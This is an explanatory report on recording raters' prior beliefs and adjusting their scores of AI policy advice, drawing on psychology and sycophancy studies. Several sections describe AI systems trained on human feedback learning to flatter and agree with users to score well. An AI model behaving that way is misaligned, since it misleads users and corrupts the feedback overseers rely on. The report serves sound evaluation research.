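# Recording raters' prior beliefs and adjusting their ratings of AI advice

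## What does recording a rater's beliefs first set out to fix?

Developers and researchers judge AI advice largely by asking people, called raters, to score it or to choose between two pieces of it. On questions of strategy or policy, most raters already hold a view before they read the advice, and they tend to score it higher when it agrees with them. One proposed remedy is to record each rater's beliefs first. The analyst then uses a statistical model to estimate how much of the rater's score comes from agreement with those beliefs, and removes that part.

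Raters' beliefs need to be recorded first because raters can rarely check advice on strategy the way they can check the solution to an equation. When an answer can be checked, someone will eventually notice a careless score.

### Why there is no answer key

Suppose a city is deciding whether to introduce a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours, and asks an AI system for advice. It receives two memos, memo A in favour of the charge and memo B against it. The city then asks 100 raters to score both memos from 1 to 7. Of these raters, 70 support the charge and 30 oppose it.

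Suppose further that the city goes ahead, and that two years later traffic in the centre has fallen by a tenth. To judge whether memo A was the better advice, we would have to know what traffic would have done without the charge, and nobody observed that. Fuel may have become more expensive, or more people may have started working from home. Had the city refused the charge, nobody would have observed traffic with it. We can observe only the outcome of the choice actually made, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the fundamental problem of causal inference. The textbook section *8.2 Problem of causal inference* illustrates it with a patient, Joyce, who receives the standard treatment and lives another four years. With the new surgery she would have died after one year, but nobody could learn that from her records.

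Medicine gets around the difficulty by randomly assigning many patients to treatments and comparing the averages. A city has only one centre, so it cannot do this. It can compare itself with similar cities or with its own past. These comparisons are informative, but they rest on assumptions about which cities are alike, and people who disagree about the charge can easily disagree about those assumptions too. The results also arrive years after someone had to decide which memo was better. The city cannot always try one option and then go back and try the other, either. *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes strategic decisions as uncertain and often irreversible.

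Researchers therefore use human judgment as a substitute for the truth. Doshi and colleagues ran two studies, each comparing language models' rankings of 60 business models with those of human experts. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) used 541 evaluations of 138 business plans by 137 judges in a startup competition, and reported an average correlation of 0.52 between the AI's scores and the judges'. But the human scores were themselves inconsistent. Individual investors' scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is usually interpreted to mean that only about a quarter of the variation in single scores reflected differences between the plans.

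Some studies ask raters to predict the long-term effects of advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice, and showed them replies to people who wanted help with self-discipline. The raters did not know which replies came from an AI. They scored each reply from 1 to 7 on six statements, then ranked the replies once for overall effectiveness and once for likely long-term benefit. The AI's lead over the human replies was larger in the ranking for long-term benefit. The study could not observe that benefit, so this result describes only the raters' forecasts.

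Automated scoring has the same problem, because people have to validate the automated judge. *PolicyLLM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between the scores of an automated judge and those of public policy doctoral candidates who applied the same rubric to the same open-ended answers. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026), AI-written policy recommendations scored poorly on measures that count shared words but well with AI judges, and the researchers then used human evaluation. If the human scorers share a political lean, an automated judge that matches them closely will very probably have it too.

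### What a rating contains

The city wants to use its raters' scores to estimate each memo's latent quality, which would include how sound its evidence and reasoning are and whether its conclusion is right. This quality is called "latent" because nobody measures it directly and analysts can only infer it from the scores.

A rater's prior is what he or she believes about the question before seeing the advice. It may be a choice (for the charge or against it), a probability, or a distribution over possible effects. The agreement score measures how closely the advice's conclusion matches the prior, from −1 (opposed) to +1 (identical). A firm supporter of the charge scores +1 with memo A and −1 with memo B, and a firm opponent scores the reverse. One natural way to convert a probability is to double it and subtract one, so a rater who is 80% sure that the charge is right scores +0.6 with memo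 A and −0.6 with memo B.

The agreement component is the part of a rating that changes with the agreement score when the advice itself is held fixed. Supporters and opponents read the same memo A, word for word, so a systematic difference between their scores cannot come from a difference in the text. In the simplest form:

rating = latent quality + *b* × agreement score + everything else

Here *b* is the number of points a rating rises when the agreement score rises by one, and "everything else" covers strictness, mood and inattention. The agreement score is a covariate in this equation, meaning a measured variable that an analyst includes in a statistical model to separate its effect from others.

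The panel's make-up can favor one memo before anyone has scored either. If all 100 raters are firm, the average agreement score is (70 − 30)/100 = +0.4 for memo A and −0.4 for memo B. This adds 0.4*b* points to memo A's average rating and takes 0.4*b* from memo B's, so memo A would finish 0.8*b* ahead even if the memos were equally good. Adding raters would not remove this bias. A panel of 10,000 with the same split would only reduce random error, which would make the city more confident in the biased result.

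A panel of 50 supporters and 50 opponents would remove the tilt in the averages, and a city that can recruit one probably should. It may not be able to if it wants transport planners and most of them think alike. Either way, it would have to ask people for their views to balance the panel, which is already most of the work of recording a prior.

The size of *b*, and whether it is always positive, are empirical questions. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) rated more sycophantic advisers (those readier to agree and flatter) as less manipulative. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants found a more sycophantic chatbot less useful.

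The agreement score also ignores the reasons behind a conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then offered each of them three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser matched both the decision that the person's values favoured and the reasons for it, another matched only the decision, and the third matched only the reasons. Participants most often chose to consult the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision (40% of choices). Similarly, a supporter of the congestion charge who cares most about clean air might give a higher rating to a memo against the charge if it argues from clean air. The agreement score for that memo would still be −1, so the model would attribute the increase in the rating to quality or noise.

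### Why the agreement component matters

If the city picks between two AI suppliers by average score, it will favour the one whose memo most raters already agreed with. Its choice will then depend partly on the raters' prior beliefs rather than on the quality of the advice.

Bias in ratings matters more when the ratings are used for training. Many developers collect preference data, which record the response a rater chose from a pair of AI responses. They use these data to train a reward model, a second model that predicts raters' choices, and then use its predictions to train the AI system or select its responses. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, describe this process for an AI system that summarises text, and observe that developers rarely treat human evaluations as measurements subject to systematic error. If raters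 choose memos partly because the memos agree with them, the reward model will give higher scores for agreement. Balancing the panel between supporters and opponents of the charge offers little protection once the system can tell what its user thinks, because it can then score well by agreeing with each user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) attributes the agreeableness of present chatbots in part to training on human feedback.

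### The procedure

In the city's case the remedy would run as follows.

1. Record the prior. Before any rater sees a memo, the city asks whether it should introduce the charge, and how sure the rater is.
2. Show the advice. Each rater reads both memos, ideally in random order.
3. Collect the rating. The rater scores each memo from 1 to 7, or says which of the two is better.
4. Estimate the agreement component. The analyst computes an agreement score for every pairing of a rater with a memo, enters it as a covariate, and estimates *b*.
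5. Report ratings with that component removed. The adjusted figure for a memo is the score that the model predicts from a rater whose agreement score is zero, and the city can print it beside the raw average.

Raters need to state their views before reading memo A, because the memo may have produced any view they state afterward. The adjusted figure in the last step is only a prediction. If the panel has very few undecided raters, the prediction depends on the assumption that ratings rise in a straight line from opponents to supporters.

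The main worries about recording a rater's prior beliefs are that asking for them may change the rating that follows, an effect called reactivity, and that adjusting for them may discard expertise. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, cites earlier findings that people can become less willing to accept a recommendation once they have made an initial decision. As an example of lost expertise, a transport economist may agree with memo A because it is right, and subtracting her agreement would then discard her knowledge along with any prejudice.

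### What researchers have tried

As of late 2026, no study on arXiv or the open web appears to run all five steps on AI advice about strategy or policy. Many studies cover individual steps, and some come close to doing all this.

The closest study is probably an experiment by Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. Two hundred participants discussed three policy proposals with a chatbot: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Before each conversation they stated their opinion and their confidence in it, and afterwards they rated the chatbot's respectfulness, its trustworthiness and their own satisfaction. These are the first three steps, applied to policy questions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the chatbot, including one told to put accuracy first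 and one told to put agreement first, and compared the ratings across versions. A developer can learn from this comparison how users receive an agreeable chatbot, but it doesn't adjust individual ratings, and the ratings concern the chatbot's manner at least as much as the merit of its advice.

Other experiments collect similar data, but to learn whether AI changes people's minds. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 participants state which way they were leaning in decisions that included support for public policies. Some then talked to a chatbot before deciding, and rated its usefulness. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied political topics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants recorded their support for gun control, and their certainty, before talking to a chatbot that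 validated them, one that challenged them or one without special instructions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured changes of belief on 65 policy questions over 4,088 conversations and also gathered users' ratings of the models. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) computed how often users and the AI agreed, and on matters of opinion its design fixed that rate at 50% at the outset, somewhat like a balanced panel. Data sets like these might support the fourth and fifth steps without new fieldwork if they keep each person's first opinion together with that person's rating.

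Statistical work on priors is most developed where an answer key exists. In research on AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, so what the judge thought beforehand matters directly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) named measuring judges' prior beliefs as a promising direction for later work. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had already recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19. They recorded each judge's initial verdict and confidence on every claim, and used regression models to examine how prior beliefs influenced the final verdicts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analysed 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for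 about half the judges to begin with the correct general belief. They asked for judges' answers before the debate because otherwise one cannot tell what the debate contributed from what the judge already knew. The same reason applies in the city. But their judges were picking the true statement out of two, so the researchers could mark each pick right or wrong, which nobody can do for the 100 raters.

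In a theoretical paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) show how to test an AI adviser without an answer key. An experimenter who independently varies a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs can infer how far the AI's political advice responds to the facts, even when the experimenter can't control those facts. The paper leaves open how to interpret a rater's score.

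Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish correct the scores without recording raters' beliefs. They estimate each rater's severity, the tendency to score everything low, and adjust the ratings for it. A supporter of the congestion charge may be generous to memo A and hard on memo B, and an opponent may do the reverse, yet both may be equally strict on average. A correction for severity alone would treat them as the same kind of rater, and memo A would keep the lead that the 70 supporters gave it.

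## How far do ratings follow what the rater already believed?

Psychologists measured how much prior beliefs affect ratings long before AI systems gave advice. In many experiments, they gave the same text to people who disagreed about its conclusion, so the results bear on the size of *b*. Some researchers asked each participant for their view beforehand, while others inferred it from group membership, which is easier but less exact.

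### Judging research

The classic experiment is Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They used an earlier questionnaire to select students who favoured or opposed capital punishment, so they had a record of each student's prior belief. Each student then read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers swapped the findings between the methods for half the students, so a preference for one method could not explain the result. Students on both sides judged the study that supported their own view to be better conducted and more convincing.

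All of these students had taken a side, so the experiment can't show whether agreement raised their ratings or disagreement lowered them. The city would need to know this because its adjusted figure is a prediction of how a neutral rater would score the advice. Koehler (1993) hypothesized that scientists would rate a study higher than a neutral observer would if its findings matched their beliefs, and lower if they did not, with a larger gap for stronger beliefs. This hypothesis is close to the equation for the city's raters.

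Koehler tested the idea on two groups, the first of which was graduate students in science. They gave better ratings to research reports whose conclusions they agreed with, and the difference was larger among those with strong beliefs. According to *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning* (Kaplan, 2009), harsh criticism of the reports they disagreed with did not account for the difference. Koehler concluded that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly when they like its result and become sceptical when they don't.

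Koehler recruited the second group from the mailing lists of parapsychological and sceptical organisations, two camps in a public dispute, and sent each person a report of an invented telepathy experiment. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post, summarises the study. He varied the result (positive or negative) and the quality of the method, for example how the experimenters randomised the targets, how they separated the sender from the receiver, and whether the judges were blind. Respondents answered nine questions on a seven-point scale. Both camps gave more favourable ratings to results that suited them. The sceptics did so somewhat more, but that difference was only marginally significant.

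Koehler inferred these priors from the mailing lists people were on. A few people on a sceptics' list may well have been undecided, and misclassifying them would normally make the measured effect smaller than the real one. The sample was also small. About 74 of the 195 parapsychologists he wrote to replied (38%), as did about 39 of the 131 sceptics (30%). The sceptics were divided among four versions of the report, so about ten read each, which is enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely.

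Scientific training does not seem to stop prior beliefs from affecting ratings. In *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, Doebel and Hassani (2023) gave students and psychological scientists hypothetical findings to evaluate, and beliefs about the hypothesis influenced the scientists in particular. Graduate students and faculty could recognise weak experimental results, but undergraduates could not. These findings come from a short conference abstract that gives no effect sizes. If they hold up, transport planners hired by the city could be better at spotting a bad memo but also more inclined to mark down one they disagree with.

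Kaplan asked ten undergraduates for their opinions on extrasensory perception (ESP), a heart drug and a diet, then discussed a study of each with them. None of them raised the design of the drug or diet study unprompted, but both believers and disbelievers in ESP looked for flaws in the ESP study, which had one positive and one null result. Two believers thought that untrained participants had diluted the results, while disbelievers objected that the receiver had only four pictures to choose from, and one student wanted 30. Kaplan calculated that with 30 pictures a success rate of only 6% would have been as statistically significant as the published result, but some students said they would need to see between 45% and 95%, so the redesign would probably not have persuaded them. Ten interviews can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that a rater's written reasons for a low score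 may not be what produced it.

### How many points is agreement worth?

The best available estimate comes from a study of political arguments. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 152 of the American adults they recruited online. Participants first rated eight political claims on a seven-point scale from "extremely false" to "extremely true", which the researchers coded from −3 to +3. The claims included that abortion should be legal and that cancel culture is bad for society. Participants then read one 75-word argument about each claim, four in favour and four against, and rated its quality on a six-point scale.

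Half of the arguments were good, meaning that their evidence strongly supported the conclusion. A quarter relied on the endorsement of an authority, such as a president. The remaining quarter were inconsistent, with evidence for the conclusion at the beginning and end but evidence against it in the middle. For example, one argument for legal abortion included a warning that abortion makes human lives seem disposable.

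Participants rated good arguments 0.79 points above inconsistent ones and 1.45 points above appeals to authority. But each step up the belief scale also added 0.30 points to the rating of an argument for the claim and subtracted 0.35 from the rating of an argument against it. The scale spans six steps, so at the average of 0.325 points a step, the most convinced supporters and opponents of a claim would differ by about 1.95 points when rating the same argument.

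To convert these figures into *b*, we divide the belief rating by three and reverse its sign for an argument against the claim, which gives an agreement score from −1 to +1. Ratings rise by 1.95 points over that two-unit range, so *b* is a little under 1. If the city's 70 supporters and 30 opponents used the same six-point scale and behaved like these participants, they would give memo A a lead of 0.8*b*, or about 0.78 points. That is almost exactly the gap between a good argument and one that undercuts itself halfway through, so a muddled memo A could get the same rating as a sound memo B.

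The figure for the city may be quite different. Its raters would read long memos rather than 75 words, and people may hold their views on a congestion charge less firmly than their views on abortion. The researchers also did not assign participants' beliefs at random. People who think a claim is true may know more about it, and some of the 1.95 points could reflect that knowledge.

Two members of the team, Deans-Browne and Singmann, also ran three experiments, which Carro and colleagues cite among their evidence that prior beliefs drive evaluators' judgments. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports that in the first experiment belief had roughly three times the effect of argument quality. This ratio is easy to overstate, because it depends on how bad the researchers make the bad arguments. In the 2024 data, the 1.95 points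 due to belief are 2.5 times the gap between good and inconsistent arguments, but only 1.3 times the gap between good arguments and appeals to authority. The 1.95 points are also the difference between the two ends of the belief scale. Two raters one step either side of the midpoint would differ by only 0.65 points, which is less than either gap in quality.

The third experiment in the series has the cleanest comparison. For each topic, the inconsistent arguments for the left-leaning and right-leaning positions used essentially the same sentences, in a different order and with opposite conclusions. Participants preferred the version that matched their own political leaning. Both versions contained the same evidence, so its merits can hardly explain the preference.

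If agreement helps a bad argument more than a good one, the city can't use one value of *b* for every memo. Deans-Browne and colleagues looked for this difference in the 2024 data and did not find it. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, recorded people's beliefs about spanking and television violence in a screening questionnaire and then asked them to judge one-sentence arguments. In their first experiment, beliefs did not predict how well people told sound arguments from unsound ones, although people were more willing to call an argument sound if they believed its claim. Both results fit a model in which agreement raises the ratings of good and bad arguments by about the same amount.

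One exception appears in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, where Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) reduced their ratings to two categories, strong and weak, and found that people with stronger beliefs were better at distinguishing good arguments from bad. They suspect that the discrepancy arises from the assumptions of the two statistical models. Until this is settled, it would be safer for an analyst to check whether *b* differs between strong and weak memos than to assume that it doesn't.

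By contrast, *How to evaluate an argument like a scientist* (Jarrett, 2016) describes research in which participants judged arguments by their internal consistency and quality rather than by their own knowledge or opinions. Raters may therefore be able to set their views aside under some conditions, and the topic probably matters a good deal. The most precise numbers come largely from one group of researchers. FORRT's replication database entry, *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, lists one successful replication of the three-experiment paper, the 2024 study by the same team. Many independent sources support the much older general finding, but not the figure of nearly one point for *b*.

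### People who work on policy

A city would probably ask officials or consultants, not a random sample of the public, to rate its memos. Research on officials and consultants has mostly measured something other than ratings.

Banuri, Dercon and Gauri's *Biased Policy Professionals* studied staff of the World Bank and of the British government's development department. The researchers showed them the same kind of numerical table, described either as results from a skin cream trial or as data on a minimum wage. Staff read the minimum wage figures less accurately, and their mistakes tended to follow their prior views. Because the task had a right answer, the study shows that experienced professionals can misread evidence on a contested policy, but it doesn't measure how many points their views would lead them to take off a report.

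In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville recorded priors directly by asking policymakers and others in development work to predict the effects of programmes. They then showed participants evaluation results and asked again. Participants revised their beliefs more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. The study measured revised beliefs, not ratings, so again we cannot calculate *b* from it. But if officials favour hopeful evidence, those who expected small benefits could still give a high rating to a memo that forecasts large ones. The agreement score would then be low and the rating high, and the model would attribute the rating to the memo's quality when it came from the officials' optimism.

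### Rating AI responses

An AI system's reply can agree with the user or with the person rating it, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a resident writes to a chatbot, "I think the congestion charge is a good idea. Should the city go ahead?", and it replies with an enthusiastic yes. A developer then asks someone who opposes the charge to rate the reply. The rater may mark it down because they think it is wrong, or mark it up because it says what the resident seemed to want to hear. Only the first reaction belongs to the agreement component, because it depends on the rater's own view of the charge.

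An early study of preference data, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), used regression on features of the text to predict which of two responses people had chosen. Whether a response matched the user's views was among the more useful predictors. The study became a standard reference for the claim that training on human feedback leads AI systems to flatter users, though the models behind its data are now several generations old. The researchers inferred agreement from the conversations and did not ask the people making the choices what they believed, so the regression could not isolate the effect of those people's own priors.

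In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) say the evidence that training on human feedback increases sycophancy is mostly observational and does not cleanly separate the possible causes. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training with a reward model.) They define agreement as a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a response endorses the position the user states or implies through the framing of the question. The number depends only on the message and the response, so it would be the same for all 100 of the city's raters. They count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's position is false, and nobody can establish that for the congestion charge.

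When users rate their own conversations, the user's view and the rater's view are normally the same. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), which studied conflicts between people, participants rated responses that took their side as higher in quality and trusted the AI behind them more. The prior here was the participant's belief about their own conduct, which is more personal than a view on traffic policy.

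The political experiments by Rathje, Ye and colleagues recorded participants' priors and are closer to the city's problem. Participants saw chatbots that validated them as unbiased and those that challenged them as highly biased. If the same is true of policy memos, asking raters whether a memo is balanced would not avoid the problem, because their answers would partly reflect which side they are on. But Conlon and Schwardmann's usefulness ratings showed that users don't reward agreement on every scale or in every setting.

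Even the experiments that recorded opinions first do not provide an estimate of *b*. The researchers randomly assigned people to an agreeable or a challenging chatbot, which shows reliably that the chatbot's behaviour caused the difference in ratings. But the two chatbots differ in more than their conclusions. The agreeable one is probably warmer and more complimentary, and it may choose different evidence. The experiments on arguments avoid this problem by comparing people with different beliefs who read the same words.

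In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2022), Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues asked more than 1,100 online participants questions such as which city a photograph showed. Participants answered by marking their confidence on a slider, then saw advice and answered again. The researchers labelled identical advice as coming from an AI for some participants and from people for others. Under either label, whether the advice agreed with participants' first answers was one of the main factors in how they responded to it.

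But they measured how much people used the advice, which is a poor guide to what people thought of it. The usual measure, called weight of advice, divides the change in a person's answer by the distance between the first answer and the advice. Someone who moves from 40 to 60 after advice of 80 has a weight of 0.5. For someone who started at 80, the formula divides by zero. A rater who already agrees completely with a memo may admire it or think it badly argued, and would give the same answer either way.

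A developer could separate the two kinds of agreement by showing raters on both sides of the question the same replies to users on both sides. Supporters and opponents of the charge would both rate a reply in favour of it, addressed in some cases to a user who supports the charge and in others to a user who opposes it. Comparing supporters' and opponents' ratings of the same exchange would measure the effect of the rater's own view, and comparing ratings of the same reply across users would measure the effect of matching the user. The design works only if the developer knows what each rater believes, and inferring this from group membership is less reliable than asking them.

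## How can a rater's prior belief be recorded?

To use a rater's view in its model, the city has to turn that view into a number. It has to decide what to ask about, then what form the answer should take, and then whether to pay raters for accuracy.

### What to ask about

The obvious way to record a rater's prior belief is to ask whether the city should introduce the charge, which is the question the memos are about. This takes a few seconds, and the answer concerns the same conclusion as the agreement score. But the answer combines what raters expect the charge to do with what they want from it.

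Suppose two raters, Anna and Ben, both support the charge. Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that it will cut traffic in the centre by at least a tenth within two years. Ben puts that chance at 20%, but supports the charge because the money would pay for buses. Memo A recommends the charge, arguing that it will cut traffic. If the city recorded only the raters' recommendations, both would score +1 with memo A. But Ben doubts the memo's main claim and may rate it lower for that reason. The analyst would then attribute his low rating to noise or poor quality, because nobody recorded the disagreement.

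People can also agree on the facts and differ in their values. A third rater, Clara, agrees with Anna that there is an 80% chance traffic will fall, but she opposes the charge because it would hit low-paid workers who have to drive hardest. Values are worth recording too, since Park and colleagues found that people often choose to consult an adviser that shares their reasons even when it recommends the opposite decision.

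The city should therefore ask raters at least whether it ought to introduce the charge and how likely the memos' main factual claim is to be true. To learn about their values, it could ask them to rank a few aims or to say in their own words what they took into account. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, point out that open questions show what comes to mind when people aren't prompted by a list of options. Someone has to read and code the answers, which is manageable for 100 raters.

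The factual question needs careful wording. Haaland and colleagues see several advantages in asking about quantities that have an objective benchmark, such as the share of income going to the top 1%, instead of asking whether inequality is high. If the city asks whether the charge will "reduce congestion", one rater may think of queues and another of the number of cars. Raters who don't know the usual range of a quantity tend to give erratic figures, but a reference point can help. In one study that Haaland and colleagues describe, people's estimates of American government debt were less scattered when the researchers first gave them a historical or foreign figure. The city could tell raters how many cars enter the centre each day now. It should not tell them what happened in other cities with a charge, because that evidence could change the belief it is trying to record.

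The city could also ask how many cars will enter the centre in two years with the charge, and how many without it. The difference between the two answers is the effect the rater expects. Economists increasingly use hypothetical scenarios like these, although some people find them hard to reason about.

General attitudes are easier to ask about, but they may reveal little about a rater's view of a particular claim. Rahman and colleagues sorted their judges with a survey on the origin of COVID-19, vaccines and masks, and then asked them to judge each specific claim. In the debate sessions, before the AI had argued anything, judges with mainstream views were right on 64.2% of the claims and sceptical judges on 62.0%, so a judge's general outlook was a poor guide to whether they would be right. Carro and colleagues recorded both general and specific beliefs. For example, they asked a general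 question about whether anyone has developed aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, and a specific one about American policy on such aircraft in the 1970s. They wrote the statements so that a person with the wrong general belief would find the wrong specific statement easier to accept.

### The form of the answer

The quickest method is a forced choice followed by a confidence rating. Both debate studies used it, with confidence rated from 0 to 100. Raters don't need to understand probability, and the confidence rating shows which raters were close to undecided but had to pick a side.

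Verbal scales, such as "very unlikely" to "very likely", are just as easy to answer, but the answers are harder to compare. Two people who expect the same number of cars may disagree about whether that number is "high". Haaland and colleagues cite research on the Iraq war in which partisanship affected how people interpreted such labels. This is a serious fault for the city, because the measure of a rater's prior would depend on the rater's politics.

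A single number, such as "traffic will fall by 8%", means the same thing from every rater. But it doesn't show how sure the rater is, and the analyst cannot tell whether 8% is the rater's average expectation or the outcome they think is most likely. Haaland and colleagues recommend a follow-up question about confidence, which also helps separate people who firmly hold a mistaken belief from people who don't know.

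A probability gives both the direction and the strength of a belief in one answer, on a scale with a fixed meaning. But many people find probabilities difficult, and the questions take longer to answer, so more raters may skip them or drop out. People who are unsure how to work out an answer also tend to answer near 50%, so 50% can come from someone who found the evidence balanced or from someone who has no idea. Visual aids help, even for people with little schooling.

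The fullest record is a distribution. In the trial-roulette method, a rater spreads counters over a row of bins, each standing for a range of outcomes. One of the city's raters might place 20 counters like this:

| Change in traffic after two years | Counters |
|---|---|
| No fall, or a rise | 2 |
| Fall of less than 5% | 1 |
| Fall of 5% to 10% | 4 |
| Fall of 10% to 20% | 9 |
| Fall of more than 20% | 4 |

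Research on these methods comes mostly from statistics, where analysts have to state their beliefs before fitting a model. *PriorWeaver* (Xiao, Oulasvirta and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and cites findings that people report distributions more accurately when they draw them whole than when they state quantiles (such as the value they think the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below). People also often reason better with counts, such as "13 times out of 20", than with probabilities. In the paper's own experiment, 17 people who knew statistical modelling but not Bayesian analysis stated their beliefs with two tools, one for building an imaginary data set on a screen and one for describing the model's parameters directly. They felt more in control with the imaginary data, and the results matched their expectations better. The sample is small and lay raters are a different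 population, but the result suggests asking raters about concrete quantities such as cars and minutes rather than anything more abstract.

One weakness of bins is that people's answers depend partly on how the researcher divides the outcomes. If the city split "fall of more than 20%" into three bins, some raters would probably move counters into that range. Every rater should at least see the same bins.

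A single answer contains some error in any format. Haaland and colleagues suggest that researchers who need precision ask for the same belief in words, as a number and as a probability, and use the answers to correct for random error. This can't correct an error that all three answers share, such as a habit of exaggerating for one's own side, and it tires respondents. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, used repetition more strictly to establish the beliefs of AI models. They asked every model each of 300 questions five times and then in different words, and discarded every question on which any model changed its stance, which left 145. The city would learn less from immediate repetition because people remember their recent answers, but it could ask a few raters a reworded question some days later.

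### Whether to pay for accuracy

Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to think carefully and be honest. Honesty is the greater concern in politics, where people may say whatever makes their party look good. Haaland and colleagues report that these payments have narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' stated beliefs about matters such as the unemployment rate, although one study of beliefs about the coronavirus found no effect. Outside politics, payment seems to change answers very little. A congestion charge is a political matter, so the city has some reason to consider paying.

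The simplest scheme is to pay raters a fixed reward for the right answer, but this shows only which outcome they think is most likely. A rater who is 60% sure that traffic will fall and one who is 95% sure would both maximize their expected earnings by answering yes. Researchers therefore use a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which people expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe.

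The binarized scoring rule is a popular recent version. A person reports a probability *q* that an event will happen, and then has a chance of winning a fixed prize. That chance is 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and 1 − *q*² if it doesn't. For someone whose true belief is *p*, the overall chance of winning is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*p* − *q*)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*, so an honest report gives the best chance of winning. This holds however the person feels about risk, because the prize is fixed. But a report that is ten percentage points off lowers the chance of winning by only one percentage point, which is worth eight cents if the prize is $8.

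Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, tested whether people tell the truth under this rule. A computer chose a red or a blue urn, and 299 students at the University of Pittsburgh saw the odds on the screen, for example an 8-in-10 chance of red. They then reported the chance of red for a chance to win $8, so a truthful student only had to copy the number. Danz and colleagues told every group that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning, but varied how much else they told them about the payment.

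| What students knew about the payment | False reports |
|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for each possible report | 41.5% |
| Exact chances, plus a calculator to combine them | 32.5% |
| A description of the rule in words | 24.5% |
| Only that accurate reports gave the best chance | 20.6% |

Clear information about the incentives thus doubled the error rate. In the group given the exact chances, 85% of students made at least one false report in ten rounds. They misreported 24.6% of the time when the odds were even and 52.8% of the time when they weren't. They shifted their reports towards 50% more often than towards the nearer extreme. In another group, students saw the chances only in feedback after each round, and the rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to about 34% in the last two.

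The rule's arithmetic suggests why. If a student believes the urn is red with probability 0.8 but reports 0.7, her chance of winning falls by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and rises by 15 if it is blue. That looks like a good trade to anyone who forgets that, by the student's own estimate, red is four times as likely. One student explained that staying near 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

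False reports were off by 17 percentage points on average. If a rater who believes 0.8 reports 0.63, the agreement score drops from +0.6 to +0.26, and errors of that size would distort the estimate of *b*. Danz and colleagues paid all their groups, so their experiment cannot show whether people report more accurately without payment, but it does show that explaining the formula is a mistake. Haaland and colleagues advise researchers who use such a rule to tell people only that truthful answers are in their interest, and to give the mathematics to those who ask.

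For the city, the bigger problem is that it can pay raters for accuracy only when their answers can be checked. Whether the charge is right can't be checked, and the city could pay for a forecast of traffic under the charge only if it went ahead, and then only two years later. It could instead pay raters for correct answers to calibration items, which are questions with known answers mixed into the task. That may make raters more careful in general, but it gives them no reason to be frank about the charge, and they might look up the answers.

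It is also unclear whether the city should remove partisan exaggeration from the prior. A rater who overstates the case for the charge out of loyalty may overrate memo A for the same reason, so the exaggerated answer might predict the rating better than a sincere one would. This is a guess, because the payment studies compare people's answers with facts and not with their later ratings.

### From a report to an agreement score

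A probability converts in the same way for a factual claim as for a recommendation. If *p* is now the probability a rater gives to the memo's claim, then

agreement score = 2*p* − 1

Anna gives 0.8 to "the charge will cut traffic", so her score is +0.6 when the memo says it will and −0.6 when the memo says it will not. Ben's scores are the reverse. Both support the charge but disagree about whether it will cut traffic, so the analyst could calculate one score for the recommendation and another for the factual claim, and enter them as separate covariates.

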